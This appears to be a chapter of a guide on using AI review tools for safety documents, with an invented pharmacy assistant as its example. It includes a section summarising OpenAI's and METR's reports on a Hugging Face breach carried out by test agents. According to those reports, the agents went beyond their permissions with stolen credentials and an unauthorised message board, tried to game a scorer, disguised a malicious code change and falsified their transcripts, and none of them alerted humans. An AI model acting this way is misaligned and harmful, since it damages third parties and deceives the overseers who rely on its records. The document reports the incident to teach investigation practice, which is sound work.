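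In the causal analysis, the tool could prompt the team to explain how it knows that Larch misread the decimal point. The technician may have left it out, or the pharmacy software may have dropped it before the question reached Larch. The range check would catch the wrong dose in all three cases, but retraining the model would help only if Larch had misread the decimal point.

The tool can suggest the most changes to the lessons, which the author writes for other people to use. It might suggest replacing "a range check" with "a check that blocks any dose above the hospital's maximum", provided the author confirms that the check does this. It should leave "we plan to" unchanged, since "we will" would turn an intention into a promise.

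### Two logs, one hour apart

Larch's server sends the on-call engineer an alert whenever a pharmacist rejects an answer. The alert for the wrong dose went out at 14:12 according to the server log, and the engineer opened it at 15:12 according to her phone system's log. The hospital is in London, where clocks in May are one hour ahead of UTC, the standard time that many servers use.

A tool might attribute the gap of exactly one hour to a time-zone error and change 15:12 to 14:12. The timeline would then show the engineer opening the alert within a minute, which may be what happened. But the phone system repeats unread alerts after 60 minutes. If she missed the first alert and opened the second, the change would remove the only sign that Larch kept answering dosing questions for an hour while nobody dealt with the fault.

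The correction could be wrong even if there was a time-zone slip. If the server uses UTC, the alert went out at 15:12 London time. A report written in London time should then keep 15:12 and convert the server's times, including the 14:10 given for the wrong dose.

The tool should ask:

> The server log shows the alert going out at 14:12, and the phone log shows the engineer opening it at 15:12. Which time zone does each system use? Does any other event appear in both logs?

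The second question lets the engineer check whether the delay was real without relying on her memory. Suppose both systems recorded a restart on 8 May. If one log shows it at 09:00 and the other at 10:00, their clocks differ by an hour. If both show 09:00, the delay was real. In either case, the timeline should give both original times, with any conversion beside them.

### Two reports on the Hugging Face incident

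The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can break into software. On 26 August, OpenAI published a technical report on the incident. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, published its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) the same day. Two METR staff and one person from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI.

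OpenAI drew on its monitoring alerts, its preserved storage and files from an outside account that the agents had used. Those files included Hugging Face credentials, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them after the attack. In its own investigation, Hugging Face had also found the name of an OpenAI server and the same outside account. These matches are strong evidence that the companies were looking at the same incident, because each had collected its records separately.

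METR worked mainly from the agents' own words. OpenAI gave it about 1,300 transcripts of what individual agents did and thought, and a copy of a message board the agents had set up without permission, which contained more than 70,000 messages and files. METR couldn't search OpenAI's systems itself, but it could ask for more data and often got it.

OpenAI chose the dates that METR could investigate and could redact any non-public information. It allowed METR to quote 30 passages of the agents' raw reasoning. METR put paraphrases of other passages in curly brackets, with angle brackets inside them where it was unsure of the meaning. It left out one passage because even a paraphrase might have seemed too precise. A review tool that summarises a witness statement could mark its own wording in the same way.

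The two reports partly depend on each other. OpenAI used METR's findings in its report, and METR relied on OpenAI's and Hugging Face's timelines for some technical details of the intrusion. If the reports agree on one of those details, both may rest on the same evidence. METR did not see OpenAI's report before publication or check its claims.

### What the outside readers added

METR estimated that about 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 took part in the attack. It found only three to six cases in which an agent considered telling a human about the misconduct, and none of those agents did.

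METR also gave a different account of the motive, concluding that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked. Many were already confident that their tasks were impossible and were looking for a way to make a false solution pass. In July, Fortune (2026) had described the models as looking for answers in Hugging Face's datasets so they could pass the test. OpenAI's technical report likewise says that agents inferred the site might host solutions.

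The lessons depend on which explanation is correct. If the agents were seeking answers, test designers should keep answers away from public sites. If impossible tasks drove them to cheat, designers should find and remove those tasks, which ExploitGym estimates make up 30 to 40% of the total. A tool reviewing the causal analysis could prompt the authors to identify evidence that distinguishes the two explanations.

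METR did not try to establish how the models learned this behaviour. The Decoder reports that METR wants full investigations to examine whether misbehaviour comes from particular training runs and whether the developer's remedies would work. METR's agreement with OpenAI excluded both questions. OpenAI writes that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. METR didn't test this claim, so a review tool should ask how OpenAI tested it.

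### Clashes in the published accounts

The incident produced several timelines, and they don't always match.

| Subject | One account | Another account | What to ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credentials an agent found on 10 July | 14 (OpenAI) | Two (METR) | Were the two part of the 14? |
| Start of the message board on 8 July | 16:01 UTC (OpenAI) | About 23:00 UTC (METR) | What counts as the first message? |
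| Actions by the agents | "Tens of thousands" (Hugging Face) | A log of "more than 17,000" events (same post) | Does the log cover every action? |

METR's report contains a possible explanation for the different message board times. The agent that started the main board had discovered seven hours earlier that it could create entries, and had made some as tests. Seven hours before 23:00 is 16:00, so OpenAI may have recorded the time of a test entry. Alternatively, it may have recorded the time of a message on a smaller board that other agents were using by 17:00. Both reports could have the right times but use "first" in different senses.

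According to Dubach's summary of Hugging Face's timeline in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, the agents first ran a command with full control of an outside test environment at 04:01 UTC on 9 July. OpenAI's table appears to put this at 11:34. A time-zone error would not produce a gap of 7 hours and 33 minutes, so the tool should ask whether both entries refer to the same environment and the same level of access.

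METR's report also contains a small inconsistency in a count. To find out how complete its transcripts were, METR took 100 messages at random and had an AI agent look for their authors. According to the text, 93 messages were traced to a specific action and six more only to an agent, which implies that one was not traced at all. The accompanying table lists seven messages traced only to an agent, so its rows add up to 101.

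According to a footnote, one of those messages came from an automated script that kept running after the agent's transcript ended. The message could fit in two rows, so METR may have counted it twice. A double count wouldn't change the conclusion that the transcripts cover most of the activity. Even so, a tool shouldn't subtract one from the row that seems most likely to be wrong, because only METR can check the list of messages.

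A report's wording can also conflict with its timeline. OpenAI writes that it stopped the tests "shortly after investigating the initial alert". In its table of events, the alert came at 12:03 UTC on 19 July and staff began stopping the tests at 17:37, more than five and a half hours later. "Shortly" might be fair if the investigation took most of that time. The tool should show the author both times and suggest including them so that readers can judge for themselves.

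### How well AI read the logs

Hugging Face had a language model read its log of more than 17,000 events, which it says took hours instead of the usual days. The safety filters on the first models it tried blocked the logs because they were full of real attack commands. It then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own computers, which also kept the stolen credentials in the log from leaving the company. Hugging Face did not publish an error rate.

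METR was more open about mistakes. It used GPT-5.6 Sol to search the transcripts, many of which ran to millions of tokens, and spent roughly $400,000 in free credits from OpenAI. When METR asked for cases where an agent had considered alerting a human, the model returned ten, of which only three to six were real.

The model's early search for deception missed that agents had falsified parts of their transcripts. A later search for tampering found 96 transcripts with clear evidence of it but missed others, including the transcript of the agent that had started the message board. While preparing a chart, the model left out a large amount of data, and METR didn't notice for some time. On another occasion, it invented differences between two sets of transcripts.

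The results also depended on the definition the model applied. Under a strict definition, at least 20% of the agents were interested in tampering with their transcripts. Earlier searches with looser criteria found around 50%. A report that gives either percentage should include the definition, and a tool should flag a percentage without one.

METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's code and described it as temporary diagnostics. The model's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. When METR asked for a second review, another copy of the model suggested that the first copy might have made the behaviour sound too worrying, partly because other agents had approved it.

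GPT-5.6 Sol also powered about 5% of the agents in the attack, so it was reading about what copies of itself had done. METR did not catch the model lying but couldn't rule out that it had. Investigators who can choose should probably use another company's model, although that model might make similar mistakes for other reasons.

METR thinks that a competent person with enough time would have avoided most of these errors, but nobody could have read all the transcripts in six days. The best use of the tool is therefore to find passages for people to read. It should return the exact words and their location so an investigator can check them without relying on its summary.

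AI also helped rebuild the timeline. The transcripts gave approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions. METR looked for moments when an agent had seen a clock, then estimated the times in between. To test the method, it hid about 139,000 known times and tried to recover them. The typical error was 12 seconds, and 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes, but the largest error was about nine hours. The test also over-represented stretches of transcript with many clock readings, so errors elsewhere may be larger. METR labels the times in its charts as reconstructed. If a review tool copied them into a timeline without that label, readers could mistake the estimates for recorded times.

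### When the agent can change its own log

Agents can falsify their transcripts, which investigators often treat as neutral records of what the agents did. At OpenAI, agents wrongly believed that the scorer would read their transcripts to check for cheating, so they worked on ways to falsify them. In one transcript, an agent appears to run a command that should print "REAL", but that command never ran, and the recorded output is "SPOOFTEST".

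METR found such tampering in about 7% of the transcripts. All the cases it saw were small and obvious tests, but it warns that more careful tampering would be harder to detect. The copy of the message board may also have been altered, because OpenAI made it on 20 July, a day after agents had gained enough control of the system to edit or delete messages. METR thinks significant changes are unlikely but can't rule them out.

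An agent's transcript is therefore partly its own account of events, so investigators should compare important entries with a record the agent couldn't access. For the Hugging Face attack, they could use Hugging Face's server logs. If the two differ, the review tool should flag the entry without changing it. Replacing "SPOOFTEST" with the output the command should have produced would erase the evidence of tampering.

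The same caution applies if a company asks an agent to explain an incident afterwards. The team should keep the explanation with the raw statements and record the date, the model and the question that prompted it. It can help the team decide where to look, but they shouldn't copy it into the causal analysis without other evidence.

### Reporting before the facts are in

Companies may have to report an incident long before they understand it. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most capable AI models, sets deadlines for these reports. Article 73 of the EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, does the same for high-risk AI systems.

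| Law | Event | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Critical safety incident | 15 days after discovery |
| SB 53 | Imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | 24 hours after discovery |
| Article 73 | Serious incident | 15 days after becoming aware of it |
| Article 73 | A person's death | 10 days |
| Article 73 | Widespread infringement, or serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |

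The EU deadlines are upper limits. A provider has to report as soon as it establishes a link between its system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one. Article 73 also requires the provider to inform the authorities before it alters the system in a way that could affect a later study of the causes.

The Hugging Face incident shows how little a company may know after 15 days. OpenAI linked its agents to the attack on 20 July, so a 15-day limit starting then would have expired on 4 August. At that point METR had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI later estimated to hold roughly 30% of the relevant activity. METR did not learn until its third visit, on 15 and 16 August, that agents had successfully falsified their transcripts. To meet the deadline without misleading readers, a company would have had to report by 4 August and state that its findings were incomplete.

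Both laws allow for this. Article 73 lets a provider submit an incomplete first report and complete it later, and SB 53 lets a developer amend its report when it discovers more. The safest approach is a dated first report that separates what the company knows from what it doesn't, followed by dated additions:

> **10 May:** On 9 May, Larch gave a dose ten times too high. A pharmacist stopped it. We do not know the cause. **16 May:** The pharmacy software removed the decimal point before the question reached Larch. We have found two other affected answers and told the hospital.

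Hugging Face followed much the same pattern. Dubach describes a detailed timeline on 27 July and several later corrections. The company clarified that the whole campaign lasted about four and a half days, including about two and a half inside its own systems. On 30 July, it corrected its account of who had set up the outside test environment the agents used. It also softened its claim that some customer data contained answers to the test, referring instead to apparent connections.

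Dubach suggests labelling each claim as confirmed, assessed, unknown or corrected, where "assessed" means a named source has interpreted the evidence. A review tool could flag claims without a label and prompt the author for the evidence behind any marked "confirmed". When the author adds new findings, the tool could list the earlier statements they contradict, so the author can write a dated correction for each and leave the original in place.

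Authors facing a deadline may also be tempted to fill gaps with guesses. If the form has a box for the cause and the report is due in an hour, the author may accept whatever plausible explanation the tool offers. The tool should accept "unknown" as a complete answer and ask when the company expects to know more.

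## How authors act on what the tool reports

A review tool reports that Larch's refusal rate should be 91%, not 94%. A tired author may type in the new figure without opening the log, which adds an error to the document if the finding is false. An author who has spent the morning on false findings may close this one unread, which leaves an error in place if the finding is true.

### Trusting the tool too much

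Automation bias can be strong even in experts. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and doctors' reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed was from a new AI product, but the researchers had only simulated the product. They made the first 10 suggestions correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 wrong.

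When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms that inexperienced radiologists rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8%. The share fell less for very experienced radiologists, from 82.3% to 45.5%.

An author can often check a finding by opening a log, which may protect her from the tool's mistakes better than a second look at an image protects a radiologist. But if the tool's first ten findings are about spelling and are correct, she has the same reason to trust the eleventh, which is about a refusal rate.

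A newer study, *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026), used tasks closer to AI safety work, such as judging whether an AI agent's plan was dangerous or whether a model was being deceptive. It collected judgements from 416 people on 3,957 questions. Some people worked alone. Others saw up to three possible answers from a Claude Sonnet model, each with a short reason, or worked through a version of the task that Google's Gemini had split into parts and mostly filled in.

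| Help | Correct overall | Correct where the AI alone was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet's possible answers | 61.7%, compared with 62.5% unaided | 20.6%, compared with 36.7% unaided |
| Gemini's partly completed task | 64.5%, compared with 62.5% unaided | 21.8%, compared with 36.2% unaided |

The overall scores hardly changed because people did better on the questions the AI got right and worse on those it got wrong. A human check is most valuable when the AI is wrong. For one set of detailed, unsafe plans, people working alone judged 89.7% correctly, compared with 81.2% and 84.9% with the two kinds of help. Shi and colleagues describe these comparisons as observational, so the help may not explain the whole difference.

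Offering several answers did little to help people catch Sonnet's errors. When Sonnet's top answer was wrong but another on the list was right, people choosing from the list picked the right one only 11% of the time in a test about deception and 16% in a test about values, even though they couldn't see which answer was Sonnet's top one. A review tool that offers three rewordings of a sentence may therefore protect the author less than it seems to.

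Authors can also trust a clean result too much. *Author-in-the-loop Agentic Reproducibility Auditing for a Machine Learning Conference* (Dong, Zhang and Zheng, 2026) describes an AI agent that ran authors' code to check 133 tables and figures. The check succeeded for 48, but three of those still had a problem the authors needed to explain or repair. A tool's report should list what it checked and how, so that authors don't take "no findings" as approval of a table the tool couldn't read.

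### Ignoring too much

Alert fatigue is the tendency to stop paying attention to warnings after too many false ones. If *p* is the tool's precision, then for each real error the author has to dismiss

> (1 − *p*) / *p*

false findings. Suppose she needs five minutes to check a finding:

| Precision | False findings per real error | Minutes of checking per real error |
|---|---|---|
| 83% | 0.2 | 6 |
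| 50% | 1 | 10 |
| 20% | 4 | 25 |
| 1% | 99 | 500 |

When only 20% of a tool's findings are correct, an author who dismisses them all unread makes the right decision on four out of five. If she reads them instead, there is about a one in three chance that the next five are all false, so she could easily spend half an hour without seeing any reason to continue.

The top row is roughly what Bianchi and colleagues measured for their checker. But precision depends on which errors the author cares about. Only 86 of the 316 findings they examined were both real and potentially substantive, so for an author who wants only serious errors, the tool's precision is 27%, and she reads nearly three other findings for each one she wants.

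The bottom row comes from an illustration in *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues, 2026). Suppose a model lists ten possible problems each time it reads a paper and has a 10% chance of including a critical one. After ten runs, an author would have to read about 100 problems to find one critical error. To avoid this, Google's tool divides the paper into sections, checks each in depth, then merges duplicate findings and searches the web for signs that the model has invented something.

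Authors who tried the tool were tolerant of its mistakes. Two computer science conferences, STOC and ICML, offered it to authors before the submission deadline, and 857 responded to a survey. Over 90% of respondents at each conference found the feedback mostly or very helpful, although only 55.8% at STOC and 64.8% at ICML thought it was mostly or entirely factual. One respondent said the tool had found "an embarrassingly simple bug that evaded us for months". At ICML, 31% of respondents ran new experiments because of the feedback.

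One valuable finding can make up for many false ones, at least for a while. But the tool ran only once on each paper, so authors had little time to tire of false findings. The survey received less than one response for every five of the more than 4,700 submissions reviewed, and authors who gave up on the feedback may also have skipped the survey. An engineer who maintains a safety case for ten years, with new findings at each revision, may be much less patient.

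### Showing evidence or a verdict

How a tool presents its findings can affect whether people rely on them too much. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Human-AI Complementarity* by asking people whether sentences written by Gemini were factually accurate. For each sentence, an AI assistant had already searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about them and given a verdict with a confidence score.

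The researchers ran ten versions of the task, each with a different group of people, averaging about 72 per group. One group had no help, and the other nine saw different parts of the assistant's work. The main comparison used 280 sentences on which the assistant was unsure. The assistant was right on about 60% of these, while people without help scored 69.3%.

The only group that significantly improved on that score saw the search results and quotations without the assistant's reasoning or verdict, and scored 73.3%. They did better than the unaided group when the assistant's hidden verdict was right (79.3% compared with 71.3%) and no worse when it was wrong (64.0% compared with 61.5%).

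People who also saw the reasoning and verdict scored 86% when the assistant was right. When it was wrong, they did significantly worse than people with no help, which cancelled out most of the benefit. Adding a confidence score to the verdict also led to over-reliance. Showing the verdict alone did no statistically significant harm, so the danger seems to come mainly from pairing a verdict with something persuasive.

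When the researchers later repeated part of the experiment with people from the same pool, the participants' unaided accuracy on the full set of sentences was 82.7%, up from 75.1%. The evidence no longer improved their accuracy significantly, and the full output, with verdict and confidence, reduced it.

This later result is probably the better guide for safety documents, because an engineer checking her own test results is more like the practised group. She may gain little from quotations the tool selects from a log she knows well, and a confident explanation could still mislead her. She can also guess the tool's verdict from being shown two passages at all, so evidence without a verdict is less neutral in a review than it was in the experiment.

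### Who sees the suggestion and who makes the change

In the largest trial of AI feedback, the tool could not edit the text. Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (*Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?*, 2025) randomly selected about half of nearly 45,000 peer reviews at ICLR 2025, an AI conference, to receive feedback. About an hour after a reviewer submitted a review, the tool commented on passages that were vague, rude or based on a misreading of the submitted paper. The reviewer could revise the review or ignore the comments, which the submitted paper's authors never saw.

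Reviewers revised 26.6% of the reviews that received comments, compared with 9.4% in the control group. The first figure leaves out selected reviews that received no comments, mostly because the tool found nothing to improve, so the comparison slightly exaggerates the effect. With those included, reviewers revised at least 22.4% of the selected reviews, still more than twice the control rate. Two AI researchers also compared the old and new versions of 100 reviews in which the reviewer had adopted most of the comments. Without knowing which version was which, they preferred the new one in 89 cases.

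Reviewers used about 12,200 of the tool's 69,836 comments, or roughly one in six, according to an LLM that compared the versions before and after revision. Reviewers who made revisions used about two-thirds of the comments they received, and they tended to use a larger share when they received fewer. The researchers didn't randomise the number of comments, so this doesn't prove that a shorter list works better. They had already removed superficial comments to avoid annoying people.

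Meta tested who should see a suggested correction. When a reviewer asked for a change to some code, an AI tool drafted it. *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (Maddila, Ghorbani and colleagues, 2025) reports two randomised trials comparing this with ordinary code review. In the first trial, both the reviewer and the code's author saw the AI's draft. The code spent 5.5% longer in review, and reviewers spent either 5.5% or 6.7% longer looking at it (the paper's text and results table disagree). Reviewers told the team they felt they had to check the AI's code as well as the author's.

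In the second trial, authors saw the draft by default, but reviewers had to click to see it. The slowdown was too small to be statistically significant, and authors applied about a fifth of the drafts they saw, a similar share to before.

It makes sense for a safety document's author to deal with the tool's findings before the reviewer does. But Meta treated extra review time as a harm, and the trials didn't measure whether the slower reviewers caught more bad code. A safety board might accept spending 5% longer on review if it caught more errors that way. Meta's tool also showed a draft only if it had passed automated tests or a reviewer had approved it. No automated test can show that a new sentence about dosing risk is true, so a safety reviewer should still see serious findings and what the author did about them.

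### Statcheck, a tool that only flags

Psychologists have used statcheck, a program that looks for mistakes in *p*-values, since long before LLMs could review papers. A *p*-value is the chance of getting a result at least as extreme as the one observed if there is no real effect, and psychologists usually call a result "significant" if its *p*-value is below .05. Nuijten and Polanin (2020), in *statcheck*, say the program is meant to identify inconsistencies so that researchers can correct them.

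*Statistical reporting inconsistencies in experimental philosophy* describes how Statcheck converts a paper to plain text, finds each test result and recalculates the *p*-value from the other reported numbers. If the reported and recalculated values differ by more than rounding allows, Statcheck reports an inconsistency. If the difference would also change whether the result is significant, it reports a gross inconsistency.

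Suppose a paper gives *t*(28) = 1.90, *p* = .034. For a two-sided test, which looks for a difference in either direction, the *p*-value should be .068, so the result isn't significant. But .034 is correct for a one-sided test, which looks for a difference in one direction only. Statcheck accepts the smaller value if a word such as "one-sided" appears in the paper. Otherwise it flags the result, and the author has to say whether she ran a one-sided test, mistyped 1.90 or got the *p*-value wrong. A tool that automatically changed .034 to .068 would be right only if the *p*-value was the mistake.

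Statcheck's overall accuracy in flagging inconsistencies is between 96.2% and 99.9%. This figure also counts the correct results that statcheck leaves unflagged, so the program's precision may be lower. Statcheck reads only results in the standard format of the American Psychological Association and can't read them from tables. A paper without flags may therefore have no mistakes, or no results that statcheck could read.

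There is some evidence that using statcheck helps. *Implementing statcheck during peer review is related to a steep decline* (2024) compared more than 7,000 articles from two psychology journals that introduced statcheck and two similar journals that didn't, before and after the change. Inconsistencies, including those that affected significance, fell considerably more steeply in the journals with statcheck. The journals weren't assigned at random, so other reforms could explain part of the fall. Authors may also have become more careful before the tool found anything. *Verifying the accuracy of statistical significance testing in Campbell Collaboration systematic reviews* suggests that knowing about the check might be enough to change how people prepare a manuscript.

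Statcheck's success probably extends to model card figures that an author can recalculate in a minute. It is less relevant to a finding that a test was too easy or a risk rating too low, because the author can dispute that kind of finding indefinitely.

### Authors with a stake in the answer

Jain and colleagues' raters had no reason to want a sentence to be true, and peer reviewers lose little by making a vague comment more specific. But someone writing a safety document may be hoping to release a product next week. She is likely to welcome a finding that makes the product look safer and to search harder for faults in a finding that would delay the release.

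The psychology literature contains a possible sign of this. *The prevalence of statistical reporting errors in psychology (1985–2013)* used statcheck and found a gross inconsistency in one in eight papers. Gross inconsistencies were more common among results reported as significant, which researchers generally prefer. Authors may check a disappointing result more carefully than a pleasing one. Alternatively, mistakes may go equally in both directions, and journals may be more likely to publish the ones that produce a significant result.

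STAI-X 2026, the conference that Dong and colleagues studied, offers a better comparison because a paper with an unresolved problem could not appear in its proceedings. Each author first filled in a checklist for every table and figure, giving the command that produced it and any reason why others couldn't fully reproduce it. The AI agent then ran the code and drafted questions, and a human reviewer decided which ones to send to the author. After the author replied or repaired the code, the agent checked again and a human reviewer decided whether to close the matter.

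Of the 85 checks that failed in the first round, 68 needed no action from the author. The data might be private, for example, or the full experiment might take too long to run. If the conference had sent every failed check to an author, only 17 (20%) would have been worth sending. The declarations and the human filter spared authors questions about the other 68.

The reviewers eventually closed all 20 questions they sent, although in some cases nobody had confirmed that the code fully reproduced the result. This suggests authors will deal with unwelcome findings when publication depends on it and somebody else decides whether their answer is good enough. It doesn't show that they would if they could close the questions themselves.

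An author's explanations can also mislead the tool. *Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant for Scientific Papers* (2024) describes an LLM that checks authors' answers to a conference checklist. In a test recounted by Dong and colleagues, rewriting the explanations made the LLM's assessments more favourable, though the papers had not changed. If Larch's author declares that a server fault stopped 16 requests, the tool should look for the fault in the log before it drops the finding.

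### A procedure for handling findings

None of these experiments tested a complete procedure for safety documents, but together they support a fairly simple one.

Before seeing the tool's findings, the author reads the draft and saves a short list of the claims she doubts most. Jain and colleagues cite earlier research in which people over-relied on an AI's advice less when they had to decide before seeing it. ICLR's reviewers had also finished their reviews before the tool commented.

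A first pass takes time, and its benefit may be small. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) reports that combining separate human and AI judgements improved accuracy by only 0.4 percentage points over AI alone, because people were right and the AI wrong on just 8.9% of items. But an engineer who ran a test often knows things about it that a general participant or an AI could not know. If she has only an hour to read, she should spend it on the main claims and the sentences about risk.

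The tool shows the evidence for each finding before its explanation. For example, it puts the sentence about the refusal rate beside the table and prompts the author to explain how the two fit together. The author writes a brief answer, then opens the tool's explanation. The tool should leave out confidence scores at least until she has answered.

The author sees all serious findings, but minor ones come in small batches, perhaps ten at a time, with the rest in a list she can open later. A serious finding is one that could change a result, a stated limit, an instruction to users or a conclusion about risk. Bianchi and colleagues' results showed that the tool's own rating isn't a safe way to separate serious findings from minor ones, so anything that involves a number, a unit, a "not" or a word like "low" should count as serious until a person decides otherwise.

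Running the tool early also helps. ICLR reviewers who submitted well before the deadline were more likely to revise their reviews. Those reviewers may have been more conscientious, but an author with a week left can at least rerun a test, which she can't do an hour before release.

Each serious finding gets a disposition, which is a recorded decision to accept, reject or refer it, with the reason and the name of whoever decided. If the author rejects a finding that affects a conclusion about risk, a second person has to agree. That person should have no bonus or deadline that depends on the release, and should look at the evidence before reading the author's reason, which could otherwise sway them as an AI's confident explanation swayed the raters in Jain and colleagues' study.

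### What the log looks like

Here is an invented disposition log for a revision of Larch's safety case:

| Finding and evidence | Disposition | Reason and change | Decided by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 2 limits Larch to one pharmacy, but Section 7 mentions two. The contract has one. | Accepted | The second pharmacy was in an early plan. Section 7 now has one. | H. Reid, author (3 minutes) |
| The text gives a refusal rate of 94%, but the table has 455 of 500. Suggested text: "91%". | Accepted with different wording | The server log shows that 16 requests never reached Larch. New text: "94% of the 484 requests that reached the model". | M. Dolny, test engineer (14 minutes) |
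| The case claims that a pharmacist checks every answer. The rota for 14 April has nobody on duty from 13:00 to 14:00. | Rejected | The pharmacy was closed. The access log shows no questions to Larch in that hour. | H. Reid (11 minutes); J. Pettit, second reader, checked the access log and agreed |
| The refusal test used version 1.2, but the hospital will receive version 1.3. | Referred | Somebody must decide whether the result still applies or the team has to repeat the test. | H. Reid, to the accountable owner, for an answer by 22 May |

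If the refusal-rate entry had only "accepted", a later reader might think that 91% was the correct rate. The reason given for the rejected finding cites the access log, so another person can check it. If the reason were only "Not a real issue", that person would have nothing to look up.

The referral has a deadline because an open question can otherwise stay in the log until after the release. If the owner hasn't answered by 22 May, the safety case should state that the team tested only version 1.2.

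### Warning signs

The clearest sign of automation bias is a run of quick acceptances. If an author accepts 30 serious findings in four minutes, she has spent eight seconds on each, hardly enough to read two passages, let alone open a log. Accepting all 30 would be suspicious even without the times, because with a precision of 83% and independent errors, the chance that all 30 findings are real is about 0.4%. Another sign is that nobody ever changes the wording when accepting a finding, since people who think about suggestions usually want to change some of them.

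Quick rejections with the same pasted reason suggest alert fatigue. The team should look at which kinds of finding authors reject. If 19 of 20 findings about the format of units are false, the team can fix that check or switch it off. It shouldn't switch off a check on risk claims just because authors keep rejecting its findings, since those findings may be correct.

To check whether the author's decisions are biased, a second reader can divide the tool's findings into those that would make the system look safer and those that would make it look more dangerous. Suppose the author accepted 11 of 12 findings in the safer group and 2 of 12 in the more dangerous group. This pattern alone doesn't prove bias, because the tool might be worse at spotting dangers. The second reader should therefore recheck some decisions from both groups against the original records.

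An empty log also needs an explanation. The draft may be excellent, the tool may have failed to open the appendix, or someone may have fixed problems informally and recorded only the easy ones.

Authors can learn to produce a log that looks right. An author can leave a finding open during a ten-minute break, and the log will count the break as time spent on the finding. If managers set a target for the share of findings that authors reject, authors will adjust their decisions to meet it. The log is therefore better for choosing which decisions to recheck than for judging authors by its numbers.

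## Who is responsible once a tool has shaped the text

Suppose a hospital relies on a sentence in Larch's safety case, the sentence is false, and a review tool wrote it. The developer may blame the company that sold it the tool. That company may reply that the developer's own author accepted the wording, and the author may say that she had 200 other suggestions to get through that afternoon. They could all be partly right, because people use "responsible" for at least four things:

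- Authorship: who composed the words.
- Endorsement: who asserts that they are true.
- Accountability: who has to explain them, and correct them if they are wrong.
- Liability: who pays compensation or a fine.

People divided these roles long before LLMs. A speechwriter writes words that a minister endorses and has to explain to parliament. A review tool can take over some of the authorship, but the other three roles stay with people and companies.

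### A typo, a softened warning and a rejected finding

| What happens | Who composed the words | Who asserts them | Who must explain them | Who may have to pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The tool changes "Lrach" to "Larch" | The author, apart from one word | The accountable owner | The owner, who allowed this kind of edit | The developer, though a loss is unlikely |
| The tool softens a warning and the author clicks "accept" | The tool | The author, then the owner | Both of them | The developer |
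| The tool finds a real error and the author rejects the finding | The author | The author, then the owner | The author, for the rejection as well as the sentence | The developer, perhaps with a weaker defence |

In the second case, the author writes "Larch has given a dose ten times too high and could do so again." The tool suggests "Larch may occasionally give an inaccurate dose", and she accepts it without comparing the two. She didn't write the new sentence and may hardly have read it, but accepting it is still an endorsement, because readers assume that somebody at the company vouches for the text. If the hospital asks why the warning no longer mentions the size of the error, answering that the tool suggested the change gives the hospital no reason to believe the new sentence.

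In the third case, the safety case states that the range check blocks any dose above the safe maximum. The tool reports that the check also applies the adult maximum to children, and the author rejects the finding as "not relevant". The tool added no text to the document, but the author has more to explain than in the second case, because she had a specific warning and could have checked it in minutes.

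So the number of words a tool wrote is a poor guide to who is responsible. The developer may be able to recover some of a loss under its contract with the tool's supplier, but it still has to explain the sentence to the hospital.

### Why a tool cannot be the author

Medical journals have had to decide whether an LLM can be an author. *Defining the Role of Authors and Contributors*, from the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), sets four conditions for authorship. An author must contribute substantially to the work, help to draft it or review it critically, approve the final version, and agree to be accountable for it. Being accountable means making sure that somebody investigates and resolves any question about the work's accuracy or integrity.

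An LLM can draft text and may help with the analysis. But the ICMJE holds that a chatbot can't be an author because it can't be responsible for a work's accuracy, integrity and originality, and that humans are responsible for everything they submit. The Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), which also issues guidance to journals, adds that AI tools aren't legal entities, so they can't declare a conflict of interest or manage copyright.

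An LLM can't take responsibility for a text, even though it will answer any question about it. If asked why it softened the warning, it would offer a reason at once, and an agent with the right access could even rerun the refusal test. But the tool can't commit the developer to withdrawing the safety case, and it has no job, licence or money to lose if its answer is careless.

*Responsibility is not required for authorship* (2025), an article in the *Journal of Medical Ethics*, accepts that AIs can't be answerable in this way but disputes that authors have to be. This view has some merit, since an engineer who wrote part of a reactor's safety case in 1990 and has since died is still its author, though she can't answer for it. But the plant needs a living person who can answer for it. So for safety documents, having someone accountable matters more than who counts as an author.

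Most review tools do work that wouldn't make a person an author. Under the ICMJE's rules, writing assistance, language editing and proofreading don't by themselves qualify anyone for authorship, and a tool that fixes spelling and flags mismatched figures is proofreading.

In *Use of AI by Authors*, the ICMJE bars journal authors from citing AI-generated material as a primary source. This rule would also be useful in safety cases. A safety case should cite the test log as evidence that Larch is safe, not an AI review that found no errors.

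### A signature on 300 pages

A human signature may also mean little, because the signer may not have checked the document. At three minutes a page, a 300-page system card takes 15 hours to read. Tracing 1,000 figures to their records at five minutes each would add about 83 hours. An executive who signs the card the evening before release has done neither, so she can't explain most of the figures. The journals make much the same complaint about chatbots.

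A signature still has some value, because someone who could lose her job over a document has a reason to ask questions before she signs it. But she can't judge the answers if she doesn't know the evidence.

The developer can deal with much of this by dividing the sign-off among the people who hold the evidence. The ICMJE expects something similar of co-authors. Each should be able to identify who is responsible for the other parts of the work, and should have confidence in the integrity of those contributions. Its January 2026 revision, ICMJE (2026), adds that all authors should be able to review the data behind the results. For Larch's safety case, one of the sign-offs might be:

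> I ran the refusal test on 3 March. I have checked every figure in Section 3 against the server log. I have not checked how Section 1 summarises them. M. Dolny, test engineer

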